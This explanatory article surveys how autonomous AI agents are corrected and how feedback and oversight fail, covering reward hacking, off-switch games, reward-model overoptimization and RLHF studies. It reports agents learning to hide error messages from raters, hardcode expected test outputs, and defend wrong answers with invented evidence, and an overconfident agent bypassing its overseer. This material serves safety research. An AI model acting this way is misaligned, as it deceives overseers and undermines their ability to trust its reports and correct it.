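# Feedback loops and flawed oversight as causes of failure in autonomous AI systems

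## How an autonomous AI system gets corrected

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by choosing actions and using tools, with little human direction. Most current agents combine a language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text) with ordinary software. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), agents usually have a memory, a web browser, control of a computer, and code that connects these to the model. People use agents to search the web, write software and buy things online.

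An AI agent works from the results of its own earlier actions, so a mistake at one step can become the starting point for the next. Feedback, which is information about how well the agent is doing, corrects the agent by changing what it does next or how developers train it. Research on how this correction fails draws on control engineering, machine learning, the psychology of automation and accident investigation.

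Autonomy is a matter of degree. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes scales from a system with a single automated task to one that performs every task without oversight, and notes that no fully autonomous agent is yet in operation. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of products on the market, includes a system only if it can do most of its tasks independently while still relying on a person for critical decisions. In practice, the system must be able to change things on a computer and choose its own tools. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a highly autonomous agent as one that decides and acts on its own, and an agent with low autonomy as one that often stops for approval. The same model can run either way, so the amount of human correction depends largely on how someone chose to set it up.

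### One bug, step by step

Suppose a shop's website charges the wrong tax on some orders, and an engineer asks an agent to fix it. The agent finds the function that computes the tax and runs the project's tests, which are small programs that call a piece of code and check its answer. One test fails because the code returns 8.20 instead of 8.25. The agent edits the function and runs the tests again. A different test now fails, so the agent makes another edit, and all the tests pass. It then writes a summary and asks for permission to put the change on the live site. The full sequence of the agent's observations, reasoning and actions on the task is called its trajectory.

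All control engineering uses the same cycle. *Overview of the Field*, a survey chapter on control engineering, describes a controller that senses how a system is operating, compares this with the desired behaviour, computes a correction and carries it out. Here the test run does the sensing and comparing, the language model computes the correction, and the edit carries it out.

*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) describes a large difference between the feedback that AI agents and older machines receive. A conventional controller typically receives a numerical measurement, while an agent receives text, such as an error message or a page of search results. The text needs interpreting, usually by the same model that made the mistake.

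The model also receives only the input its harness gives it. The harness is the software that assembles the model's input at each step, runs the tools, and determines when to retry or stop. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a loop. At each step, the harness selects part of the agent's state, which is all its working text and stored memory, and passes it to the model. The model produces an action, the environment returns an observation, and the harness adds the result to the next state. If the harness trims a long test log and removes the line that reports the failure, the model has no failure to respond to. The paper concludes that an agent's response to an anomaly depends on the harness and does not improve with a better model. That seems too strong, because although no model can respond to a line it doesn't receive,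 a better model is more likely to spot what is wrong in the same log.

### Three loops at three speeds

Each pass through the task loop, the cycle of editing and testing, takes seconds or minutes. The loop corrects a bad edit more easily than a wrong goal. If ten different edits to the tax function all fail, the agent may have misunderstood the problem. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* therefore proposes adding a slower process that revises the current goal when the agent keeps straying outside acceptable bounds.

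The training loop takes far longer, often weeks or months. Developers have a model attempt many tasks, and a grader (a program, another model or a person) scores each attempt. Training then adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. For the tax bug, the grader might run tests that the agent never saw. Where no such test exists, people can compare outputs and mark the one they prefer, and *When control meets large language models* (2026) treats these preferences as the supervisory signal of a closed loop. Either way, the score is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want. Both corrections and mistakes made in training carry over into every later task.

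The oversight loop surrounds the running system. A monitor, an automated system that inspects an agent's actions or reasoning, raises alarms. An overseer, the person responsible for watching the agent, approves its actions or stops it. When the agent asks a person for permission before changing the live site, that request is an approval prompt. If the bad change goes out anyway, incident response begins, and engineers withdraw the change, cut off the agent's access and look for the cause. The loop may finish within a second, as when a monitor blocks a command, or take days.

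In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out that the overseer of a commercial agent is commonly its user, who is also trying to get their own work done. They also explain that testing before release cannot replace oversight. Developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take.

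### Feedback that shrinks errors and feedback that enlarges them

A thermostat turns the heating on when a room is colder than the set temperature and off when it is warmer. Every departure from the target triggers a push in the opposite direction. This is negative feedback, and it tends to shrink errors.

Delays can still make a feedback loop go wrong. *Overview of the Field* explains that the heating system and the sensor both respond late, so a thermostat that waits for the room to reach the target temperature will overshoot it. A good thermostat turns the heating off slightly early.

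When a microphone is close to its own loudspeaker, it picks up a faint sound from the speaker, the amplifier strengthens it, the speaker plays it louder, and the microphone picks it up again. This is positive feedback, where "positive" means that the returning sound adds to the original, not that the effect is good. Whether the sound grows or fades depends on how much of it returns after each trip. If it comes back 10% stronger every time, it is about 2.6 times as loud after ten trips and keeps rising until the amplifier reaches its limit. If it comes back 10% weaker, about a third of it remains after ten trips and it dies away.

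Flawed oversight can also reinforce itself. Mitchell and colleagues describe a tired overseer who approves plans quickly because they read well. If developers count those approvals as successes and train on them, the next model learns to produce smoother summaries and plans that are easier to skim, which further reduces the overseer's attention. They present this as a possible loop, based on how training works and what is known about tired reviewers.

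An error can do damage without growing. Suppose the agent's fix rounds every order down by a cent. The shop's total loss mounts for as long as the code runs, but the error persists without growing, since the thousandth order is exactly as wrong as the first. Now suppose the agent also writes tests for the refund code and copies the expected values from its own faulty function. Correct refund code fails these tests, so the agent changes it to match. This error grows because the tests used to judge other code now contain it. Delay does harm in both cases, but with a growing error each further hour does more harm than the hour before.

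Engineers' usual notion of stability rules out only errors that grow. *Overview of the Field* defines a stable loop as one in which bounded disturbances produce bounded errors. Zhang and colleagues apply the idea to agents. They write V(s) for the distance between the agent's state and the nearest state consistent with its goal, and call a run stable if E[V(sₜ₊₁) | sₜ] ≤ V(sₜ) at every step t, which means that the distance is never expected to increase. A stable agent can therefore be wrong at every step, for example by always being off by one cent.

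### How a loop fails

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of finding hazards in which engineers draw a system as a set of control loops and ask how each could go wrong. The *STPA Handbook* attributes a controller's inaccurate model of events to feedback that is incorrect, misread, ignored, late, lost, or missing from the design. It also lists four ways an action can be unsafe: omitting it, taking it where it does harm, taking it at the wrong time, and continuing it for too long or too short a time. For AI agents, these possibilities come down to five failures. The loop may measure the wrong thing, collect too little information, or respond too late, people may not act on the warning, or the correction itself may do harm.

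A feedback loop that measures the wrong thing can show no errors even when the system is failing. If the tests check the tax on three sample orders, code that is right for those three and wrong for the rest will pass, however often the tests run. In training, the same gap between score and purpose allows reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

Sometimes the measure is sound but covers too little. For example, a bug in handling foreign orders survives if no test covers them. A less obvious gap is when a system gets no confirmation that its action worked. The handbook's running example is an airliner's automatic brake controller, which may fail to brake because it assumes that an earlier brake command worked. An agent makes the same assumption when it tries to save a file, receives no error message and carries on as if the file had changed.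 Overseers have the opposite problem of too much information. Mitchell and colleagues describe a stream of reasoning, tool calls and plans that arrives faster than anyone can review it, so much of what an overseer could see goes unread.

The correction delay is the time between an error and the action that stops or repairs it. Zhang and colleagues propose a narrower measure, control lag, which counts the steps between the harness detecting an anomaly and a corrective signal reaching the model. If the agent breaks the tax function at step 12, a test exposes the fault at step 30, and the agent repairs it when the signal arrives at step 33, the control lag is 3 steps and the correction delay is 21. Control lag alone would make any system that is slow to detect errors look better than it is. Zhang and colleagues give a failed tool, a malformed output and an empty result as examples of anomalies.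 A program can recognise all of these, but it may not detect a wrong number that is plausible.

Overseers may also fail to act on a timely warning. In one scenario from the *STPA Handbook*, the flight crew sees an indication that the brake controller has a fault but leaves it running because the operating procedures don't include an instruction to turn it off. People who oversee agents may stop reading what they approve after many approval prompts. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when other evidence contradicts it, also makes them less likely to intervene. Adding more overseers does not reliably solve the problem. The handbook warns that controllers working in parallel can each assume that another will act, and a monitor, a user and an on-call engineer could easily do the same.

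An intervention meant as a safeguard can itself cause harm, which is easy to forget. A crew that switches off a working brake controller loses its protection against skidding. Stopping an agent halfway through converting a customer database may leave half the records in the old format and half in the new, which could be worse than either finishing or never starting. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) includes conflicting control actions among the flaws to look for. For example, a monitor might keep reversing an edit while the agent, seeing its tests fail, keeps restoring it.

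### What each kind of evidence can show

Evidence about these failures comes from formal models, experiments on AI models, experiments on people, records of use and accident investigations. A formal model is a set of equations for how an error changes from step to step. Researchers can use it to prove that a loop must settle or must run away under certain assumptions, but not to show that a real agent meets those assumptions. Experiments on AI models are good evidence about causes because a researcher can change one component, such as the grader, and repeat the task many times. However, their results are specific to the model tested and its harness, the software around the model. Zhang and colleagues collect comparisons between harnesses, including one in which Claude Opus 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, scored 45.9% under one harness and 55.4% under another on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark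 of software tasks. For o4-mini, an OpenAI model, the gap between two harnesses on a different benchmark was nearly 48 percentage points. A failure rate measured in a laboratory may shift just as much when a company changes the harness.

Experiments on people can isolate how a warning or a screen layout affects what overseers catch. Most are short, and participants know they are being watched, so it is hard to reproduce the boredom of doing the job for months. Records of everyday use capture real stakes over long periods, but users choose their own tasks and settings, and an error that nobody noticed may leave no trace in the log. Even a clear trend can have more than one explanation. Mitchell and colleagues suggest reading a falling rate of disagreement with an agent as a sign of growing acquiescence, although a better agent would produce the same fall. They also propose planting known errors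 in the agent's output and counting how many the user catches, which could distinguish the two explanations. Accident investigations trace a single failure through the agent, the monitors and the people around it, and often give the fullest view of several loops failing together. Because they start from cases that ended badly, they cannot show how often the same flaws were present without causing an accident.

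## Formal models of errors that die out, persist or grow

The simplest model of a long task multiplies the chances of getting each step right, so an agent that gets each of n steps right with probability p has a pⁿ chance of a flawless run. Over 100 steps, that chance is about 37% at p = 0.99 and about 0.6% at p = 0.95.

These figures mislead when people read them as the chance that the task succeeds. The usual reading assumes that errors are independent, so that a mistake at step 10 has no effect on step 11. It also counts an agent that breaks a test and then fixes it as a failure. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats pⁿ as a lower bound on the success rate, where p is the chance of getting a step right when every earlier step was right. This bound doesn't require errors to be independent. An agent that can recover from its mistakes may do far better.

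### A model of live errors

A more useful model counts live errors, meaning mistakes that the agent has made and nobody has yet repaired. The version here is an illustration with invented numbers, not a measurement of any agent. Write E(t) for the expected number of live errors at step t. Then

E(t+1) = (1 + g − r)E(t) + e

where e is the number of new errors per step, g is the rate at which each live error breeds others, and r is the share of live errors that someone or something repairs at each step. Breeding is what happened when the agent in the tax example copied wrong values into the tests for the refund code. With e = 0.02 and g = 0.05, and no errors at the start, the outcome depends on r as follows.

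| Repair rate r | Live errors after 100 steps | Long run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.15 | 0.2 | stays at 0.2 |
| 0.05 | 2.0 | rises by 0.02 every step |
| 0.03 | 6.2 | grows by about 2% a step |
| 0 | 52 | grows by about 5% a step |

The number of live errors settles at e/(r − g) when r is larger than g, and grows without limit when r is smaller. In the second case, making fewer new mistakes delays the growth but does not stop it. At r = 0.03, if e is halved, the run still reaches 6.2 live errors, about 31 steps later.

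The model also shows a problem with Zhang and colleagues' stability condition, which requires that an agent's distance from its goal is never expected to increase. An agent with no live errors can only get worse, so even the run that settles at 0.2 fails this condition. Requiring the number of errors to stay bounded seems more sensible.

Delay in detecting errors can make an otherwise sufficient repair rate insufficient. Suppose each error produces further errors at rate g per step, and stays invisible for d steps before it can be repaired at rate r. It then lasts d + 1/r steps on average and produces g(d + 1/r) further errors. The total stays bounded only if that product is below 1. With r = 0.15 and no delay, the product is 0.33. A delay of 10 steps raises it to 0.83, and the number of unrepaired errors settles at 2 instead of 0.2. With a delay of 14 steps, the product exceeds 1 and the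 number of errors grows without limit, even though the repair rate is unchanged.

Faulty repairs have a similar effect. If half of all repairs introduce a new error, the effective repair rate falls from 0.15 to 0.075 and the settled number of errors rises from 0.2 to 0.8. If more than two thirds do, errors keep growing. A reviewer who introduces errors into work that was already right adds to e instead, which raises the settled number but cannot by itself start runaway growth. Li and colleagues recommend that tests of self-correction count spoiled correct answers as well as repaired errors, and both counts are needed to apply the model.

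The model assumes that every error causes new errors at the same rate and that the same share of errors is repaired at each step, however many there are. Real agents break both assumptions. A wrong file path may spoil dozens of later steps, while a typo in a comment spoils none. A reviewer facing 50 live errors is unlikely to fix seven or eight of them per step, so errors could grow faster than they do in the model. The experiments on agents can test whether g itself rises during a run.

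The same paper works out how far apart checks can be. If each stretch between checks should be entirely correct with probability at least τ, a stretch can have at most ln τ / ln p steps, rounded down. For τ = 0.5 this allows 13 steps at p = 0.95 and 68 at p = 0.99. Over 100 steps, with a check every 13 that repairs a faulty stretch 99% of the time, the chance that any check leaves an error behind is at most 3.8%. A single check at the end has a bound of only 1.0%, which looks like an argument for checking once. Li and colleagues warn against comparing the two, because the first figure includes failures that a later check might repair. I would add a more practical objection, except that it

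 is really a doubt about the 99% itself. Untangling 100 steps of accumulated mistakes is harder than untangling 13. With no repair in between, the live-error model leaves about 0.35 errors to find after 13 steps and 52 after 100.

### Imitation and compounding error

In imitation learning, developers record an expert doing a task and train a model to choose the expert's action in each recorded situation. When the model then does the task, its own actions determine which situations it faces next. After one mistake, it may face a situation that is not in the recordings.

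*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) starts from an earlier result by Ross and Bagnell that limits how much harm compounding mistakes can do. Suppose a model departs from the expert with probability ε per step in the situations the expert meets, and the loss at each step is at most 1. Over T steps, the model's total loss exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε, because the model has a chance ε of going off course at each step and may then get every remaining step wrong. For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the limit is 10, compared with 0.1 if mistakes didn't affect later situations. In a sequence-prediction example that the paper cites, the expected number of mistakes for the same ε and T is about 4.7, nearly half the limit.

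How fast the extra cost grows with the number of steps T depends on whether mistakes can be corrected. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a model has error rate ε in the situations it meets, the extra cost is at most uTε. When a driver can steer back to the middle of the road within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows at most in proportion to T. When one wrong action ruins the rest of the task, u is close to T, so the bound is close to T²ε.

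Ross and colleagues propose a training method called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The model attempts the task, the expert labels each situation the model reached with the right action, and developers add these labeled situations to the training data and retrain the model. After enough rounds, the data cover the situations that the model's own mistakes produce. Ross and colleagues prove that the uTε limit then holds, apart from a constant, for the best model produced during these rounds.

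In a kart-racing game, ordinary imitation did not improve with more data, because the expert's laps were all alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. In a Super Mario game, the ordinary learner kept getting stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped from further back and so never showed how to get free. The gain was smaller in handwriting recognition, where accuracy per character rose from 83.6% to 85.5%. Only a small part of the input in that task depends on the model's earlier guesses, so earlier errors have less effect on later ones.

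DAgger needs an expert who can name the right action in any situation the learner gets into. The Mario expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. Nobody has such a program for general office work, so an engineer would have to read each partly broken project to decide what the agent should do next. Some situations also have no right action. If an agent deletes the only copy of a database, u is large no matter how good the training was.

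### Proxy rewards that training can exploit

Reinforcement learning replaces the expert with a grader that scores the agent's own attempts. This exposes the agent to the consequences of its mistakes, but the accuracy of the scores limits how well it learns to correct them.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a strict definition of a safe proxy reward. A proxy reward is hackable if it ranks any two policies (rules for choosing actions) in the opposite order from the true reward, because switching between them could then raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. It is unhackable if no such pair exists, though it may rank two policies as equal when their true rewards differ.

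Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because ignoring the kitchen can create ties between outcomes but never reverses their order. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. If the rooms are instead worth 1, 1.5 and 3, a proxy that gives 1 for each is also hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5, above cleaning the kitchen alone, worth 3.

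The main theorem covers agents that may choose their actions at random, with any probabilities. For such an agent, a proxy can be unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if either the proxy or the true reward gives all policies the same value. The reason is easiest to see for an agent that can toss a weighted coin at the start to choose between the best policy and the worst. Suppose some third policy has the same proxy score as a coin that picks the best policy 30% of the time, but the same true value as a coin that picks it 60% of the time. A 45% coin then has a higher proxy score than the third policy but a lower true value. The proxy can be hacked in this way unless it and the true reward match each such policy to the same coin.

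The theorem also holds when only policies that already score well are considered. Skalse and colleagues prove that useful unhackable proxies do exist for a finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in that result by requiring that the policies differ in more than one direction in how often they visit each situation and take each action. With only two policies of different value, for instance, a proxy can only rank them in the correct order, tie them or reverse their order.

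Under this definition, a reversal makes a proxy hackable even if training would never find it, and Skalse and colleagues call the definition arguably too strict for that reason. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less strict test that starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy gives less true reward than the base policy did. This seems closer to what a developer wants to know, though it would not count a model as hacking if it exploited its grader but still earned more true reward than the base policy.

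Language models sample their outputs, so the theorem's assumption about policies fits them fairly well. Its assumption of a finite environment, with a reward that depends only on the current state and action, fits worse because graders often judge a whole trajectory. Only training experiments can show how often training reaches the reversals.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

People who grade an agent's work rarely see everything the agent did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when developers train an agent on comparisons of trajectories made by people who see only a log. The training then favours whatever looks best to these raters, given the log and their beliefs about what it leaves out.

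One of their examples is an agent that installs software and can hide error messages. The following numbers are invented to show the mechanism. The installation succeeds half the time, and success is worth 10. A failure is worth −4 if the log shows it and −8 if the agent hides it, because the user carries on unaware. Skipping the installation is worth 0 and, like a hidden failure, leaves the log empty. A rater who sees an empty log thinks there is a 25% chance of a hidden failure, and so values an empty log at −2.

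An agent that shows its errors earns 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 3, and the rater sees this correctly. An agent that hides them appears to earn 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 2 = 4 but actually earns 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1. Training on the rater's judgments therefore teaches the agent to hide errors. The incentive disappears if the rater thinks a hidden failure is more than 50% likely.

Lang and colleagues use the term deceptive inflation for cases where an agent looks better because the rater overestimates it more. Too much suspicion causes the opposite fault, which they call overjustification. For example, if a successful installation normally leaves no message and the rater distrusts silence, the agent learns to print long logs that nobody wants to read. Suppose the same events always produce the same log. Lang and colleagues prove that an agent that is best by the rater's judgment but not in fact must then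 show at least one of these faults, compared with a truly best agent that the rater would not have picked. The proof uses the fact that apparent value minus real value equals overestimation minus underestimation. If the agent looks better but is worse, this difference has grown, so overestimation has risen or underestimation has fallen.

One remedy is to build the rater's beliefs into the training. In tests with simulated raters, this method produced the best behaviour in three of four settings where ordinary training failed, though the paper attributes one of those three results to luck. The method can still fail when different outcomes produce the same log. In the installation example, a success looks the same whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, so the ratings reveal only an average of the two values. In the example with long logs, a silent success and a skipped installation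 also look alike, but the ratings and the rater's known beliefs are enough to work out how the two compare. Where they are not enough, fully informed ratings could supply the missing information, and the paper suggests mixing some of them with cheaper ratings based on partial information.

The analysis assumes that raters hold definite beliefs about everything they cannot see and usually prefer the option with the higher expected value, but real raters' beliefs and choices are less orderly. The paper also leaves out the agent's own reports, although current agents often finish by summarising their work. This omission probably makes its results too optimistic.

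### Loops that feed on their own data

A system can also determine which data it will later learn from. Predictive policing software uses crime records to choose where to send patrols, and the patrols add to those records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of balls in two colours, one for each of two districts. Each day a ball is drawn at random, and the only officer goes to the district with that colour. The ball is put back, and if the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour is added.

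Suppose the daily chance of finding a crime is 10% in district A and 11% in district B, and B has 60% of the balls. The officer finds crime in B on 0.6 × 11% = 6.6% of days and in A on 0.4 × 10% = 4%. B therefore receives 62% of the new balls, although its fair share is 52%. In the long run every patrol goes to B, even though its rate is only one percentage point higher. If the two rates are equal, the split settles at a random value that depends on the balls at the start, and the resulting error does not shrink as more data come in.

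Ensign and colleagues used drug-crime data from Oakland, California, to simulate two districts where the correct split of patrols was 56.7% to 43.3%. The urn model assigned all patrols to the first district. Adding crimes that residents reported, which do not depend on patrols, reduced the error but did not remove it.

"Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing" proposes a filter to offset the extra crime that patrols discover in a district because they go there more often. If a district gets 90% of patrols, the system discards 90% of the crimes that patrols discover there, and if it gets 10%, the system discards 10%. The urn model then settles at the true proportions of crime. With the same filter applied to the inputs of PredPol, a commercial program, its predictions fluctuated around the correct split, though with a lot of noise.

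The model assumes that officers and residents record crime at its true rate, an assumption the paper describes as doubtful. An AI monitor could develop the same feedback loop if reviewers examine only the actions it flags and developers retrain it on the reviewers' findings. To apply the repair, developers would need to know how likely reviewers were to examine each kind of action. Actions that are never reviewed provide no data to reweight, so reviewers would also need to examine some actions at random.

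### When an agent gains by deferring

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies how a person can correct an agent while it is operating. The agent is considering an action and can take it immediately, propose it and wait for the person to allow or block it, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. The agent's objective is whatever the person values. The person knows how much the action is worth, but the agent is uncertain.

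If the person always decides correctly, waiting for their decision is never worse than the alternatives. It is better whenever the action might be good or bad, because the person allows it if it is good and blocks it if it is bad. An agent that is certain of the action's value gains nothing from waiting, and does worse by waiting if the person might err.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3, and the overseer makes the wrong decision with probability q. Acting at once is worth 7 − 3 = 4 on average. Deferring is worth 7(1 − q) from good actions the overseer allows, minus 3q from bad ones it allows, or 7 − 10q in total. Deferring is better only if q is below 0.3. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, the threshold is the probability that the action is bad, so an agent that is right 95% of the time should defer only to an overseer that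 errs less than 5% of the time. Larger losses raise the threshold. If that agent's bad actions were worth −100 instead of −10, deferring would be better up to an error rate of about 34%.

The original paper assumes that people err less when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any pattern of human error and any beliefs the agent has, and finds that the agent's choice depends on five statistics. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also show that making the agent less certain than the evidence warrants strengthens its incentive to wait but makes it less useful. It loses more usefulness when it has more actions to choose from.

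The game's central assumption is that the agent values what the overseer values, but developers train current agents on proxy rewards and not directly on the overseer's values. An agent's estimates may also be wrong. Suppose the agent puts the chance that an action is good at 0.7 when it is really 0.5, and the overseer errs 40% of the time. The agent calculates that acting is worth 4 and deferring is worth 3, but the true values are 0 and 1. An overconfident agent would therefore bypass the overseer even though deferring would be better, despite the overseer's frequent errors.

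The game also has only one decision and no penalty for asking. If a request takes up the overseer's time, deferring at q = 0.1 is worthwhile only while the resulting loss is below 2. Over many requests q may also rise, which is a question for the studies of overseers. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown more like an emergency stop, whose value should not depend on the task. It requires that the agent neither block nor cause its own shutdown. This seems the safer design goal for a dangerous agent, since the stop should work even when the agent calculates that the overseer is mistaken.

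### Is human judgment structurally required?

Li and colleagues make the broadest claim in this literature, that human judgment is an "ineliminable structural requirement" of AI systems that serve human purposes. They first argue that a monitor that reads only the record of a run cannot always tell whether the agent kept to its goal. If the agent keeps to its goal in one run and departs from it in another, but both runs leave the same record, the monitor must give the same verdict on both and so is wrong about one. Adding more monitors that read the same record does not solve this.

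In their example, an agent must update service A and tries to reach it through an alias, a name that stands for a service. The alias leads to A in one environment and to B in the other, but the agent receives the same messages in both, so it can't tell which service the alias leads to. The raters in Lang and colleagues' example face the same difficulty when different outcomes produce the same log.

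The argument is valid, but the outside information it shows to be necessary need not come from a person. A program can look up which service the alias leads to, and Li and colleagues accept that such checks can then run automatically. The argument also rules out only a monitor that is always right, so one that is right 99% of the time could still be well worth having.

The second argument concerns predicting whether an agent will keep its goal forever. For an agent that simulates an arbitrary computer program and changes its goal if that program ever stops, this requires predicting whether the program will run forever. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every program. The proof allows unlimited memory and time, but deployed agents run for a limited time on limited machines, and simulation can show whether a program stops within any fixed number of steps. People have no known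 method for solving Turing's problem either, so the result gives no reason to prefer a human checker.

The remaining claim is that only the person or institution entitled to set an agent's goal can revise it. This follows from the paper's definition of the goal as the standard which that person or institution sets. Many people would accept the claim on moral or legal grounds, but the mathematics does not prove it. The claim also leaves open at what stage people should do their checking. For work that a program can verify completely, Li and colleagues allow human involvement during the run to fall almost to zero, with people reviewing the specification beforehand.

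## Training experiments with faulty rewards

In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at the same task, and the training software compares each attempt's score with the group's average. The software then adjusts the model so that the choices in above-average attempts become more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

Suppose a model in training makes four attempts at the tax bug. Three try to repair the calculation, fail a test and score 0. The fourth contains a list of the test orders and returns the expected figure for each, so it passes and scores 1. The average is 0.25, so training strengthens the fourth attempt with a weight of 0.75 and weakens each of the others with a weight of 0.25. These weights depend only on the scores, not on how the attempts earned them. NIST, the US standards agency, says this is why developers must design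 training tasks carefully.

A shortcut has to turn up by chance before training can strengthen it. If training compares attempts in groups of four and the shortcut appears in 1% of attempts, about 4% of groups contain it. Once it appears in 10% of attempts, 34% of groups do, so training strengthens it more often. This positive feedback ends only when every attempt in a group uses the shortcut and earns the same score. No attempt is then above the group's average, so training makes no further adjustments, and the error persists until someone changes the grader or the tasks.

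In a small example of repairing a grader, *Procedure without Judgment* (2026) trains small language models to choose a set of items that is sufficient and contains nothing superfluous. The first reward gave up to 0.25 for including the needed items, up to 0.15 for leaving out others, 0.25 for a sufficient set and 0.20 for an exactly minimal one. The models learned to pad their answers. If the right set has four items, adding four useless ones lowers the reward by about 0.28, while omitting one needed item lowers it by about 0.51. A model that is unsure about an item therefore scores better by including it.

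The revised reward gives 0.50 for the exact set and deducts 0.05 for each surplus item. The same padding now lowers the score by about 0.78, and the omission lowers it by about 0.68. Apart from a small penalty for each probe the model makes, the exact answer scored highest under both rewards. A grader can give the right answer the highest score and still reinforce a bad habit if the penalty for mistakes in one direction is small.

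### Pushing a learned grader too far

No program can score most answers to open questions, so developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as a language model is optimized more and more strongly for such a model's score. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) in place of human judges. They used its labels for pairs of answers to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then trained a language model to maximize each proxy's score and tracked the gold model's score as well. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

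For reinforcement learning, they fitted the gold score with the curve

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from those it started with. The number α sets how much the early training gains, and β sets how fast further training erodes the gain. Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data, where its predictions are less reliable. For instance, longer answers may be better within the range the proxy has met, so the proxy goes on rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

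The gold score peaks at a distance of d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls back to its starting value of zero at e times that distance (about 2.7 times). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, it peaks at 1.36 when d is about 2.7 and returns to zero when d is about 7.4. A developer who watches only the proxy score would not notice either point.

Larger reward models had a lower β. More comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A common safeguard, a penalty on moving far from the original model, had the same effect as stopping early. It did not improve the gold score at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Their formula predicts a larger benefit from collecting fresh labels during training. Splitting a run of length d into k stages, each with a new reward model, adds βd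 log k to the final score. In the invented example, two stages would raise the score at d = 2.7 from 1.36 to 2.30. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, which assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage.

The rise and fall is better established than the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the same curve fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, but a quadratic in d fits about as well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the original work found no explicit law for the number of comparisons, so nobody can use that work to calculate how many labels would be enough. The gold model in the original experiment is also correct by definition, whereas real judges make mistakes that a model may learn to exploit as well.

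### Training on human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains a model against a reward model built from people's judgments. One language model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its answers, and another wrote short programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run. The judges saw outputs from before and after training without being told which was which, and the researchers compared their verdicts with the known right answers.

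The question-answering model trained against two different reward models, one learned from careful judgments of answers and arguments and the other from the general preferences of users of the website ChatbotArena. The reward for programs was passing the two simplest tests for the problem, because judges in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and reward | Judges' errors, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
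| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, careful judgments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The judges approved 6 to 14 percentage points more outputs after training, but correctness barely improved. In the first case, they chose between two answers less accurately than chance. Less effort does not explain the decline in accuracy, since the programming judges spent slightly longer on the later outputs, 558 seconds against 540. The decline was also widespread, with between 71% and 90% of judges getting worse, depending on the task and reward. The trained model defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Its faulty programs were harder to read but passed the judges' own tests.

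When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models gave more right answers, and their wrong answers misled judges far less often. This is good evidence that the problem came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. It also shows that a better grader helps, although developers have no measure of true correctness for most tasks. The models had only about 7 billion parameters, and judges with more time might have done better. The programming result is the weakest statistically because it relies on ten people and a simulated reward, though that reward agreed with the judges almost as well as they agreed with each other.

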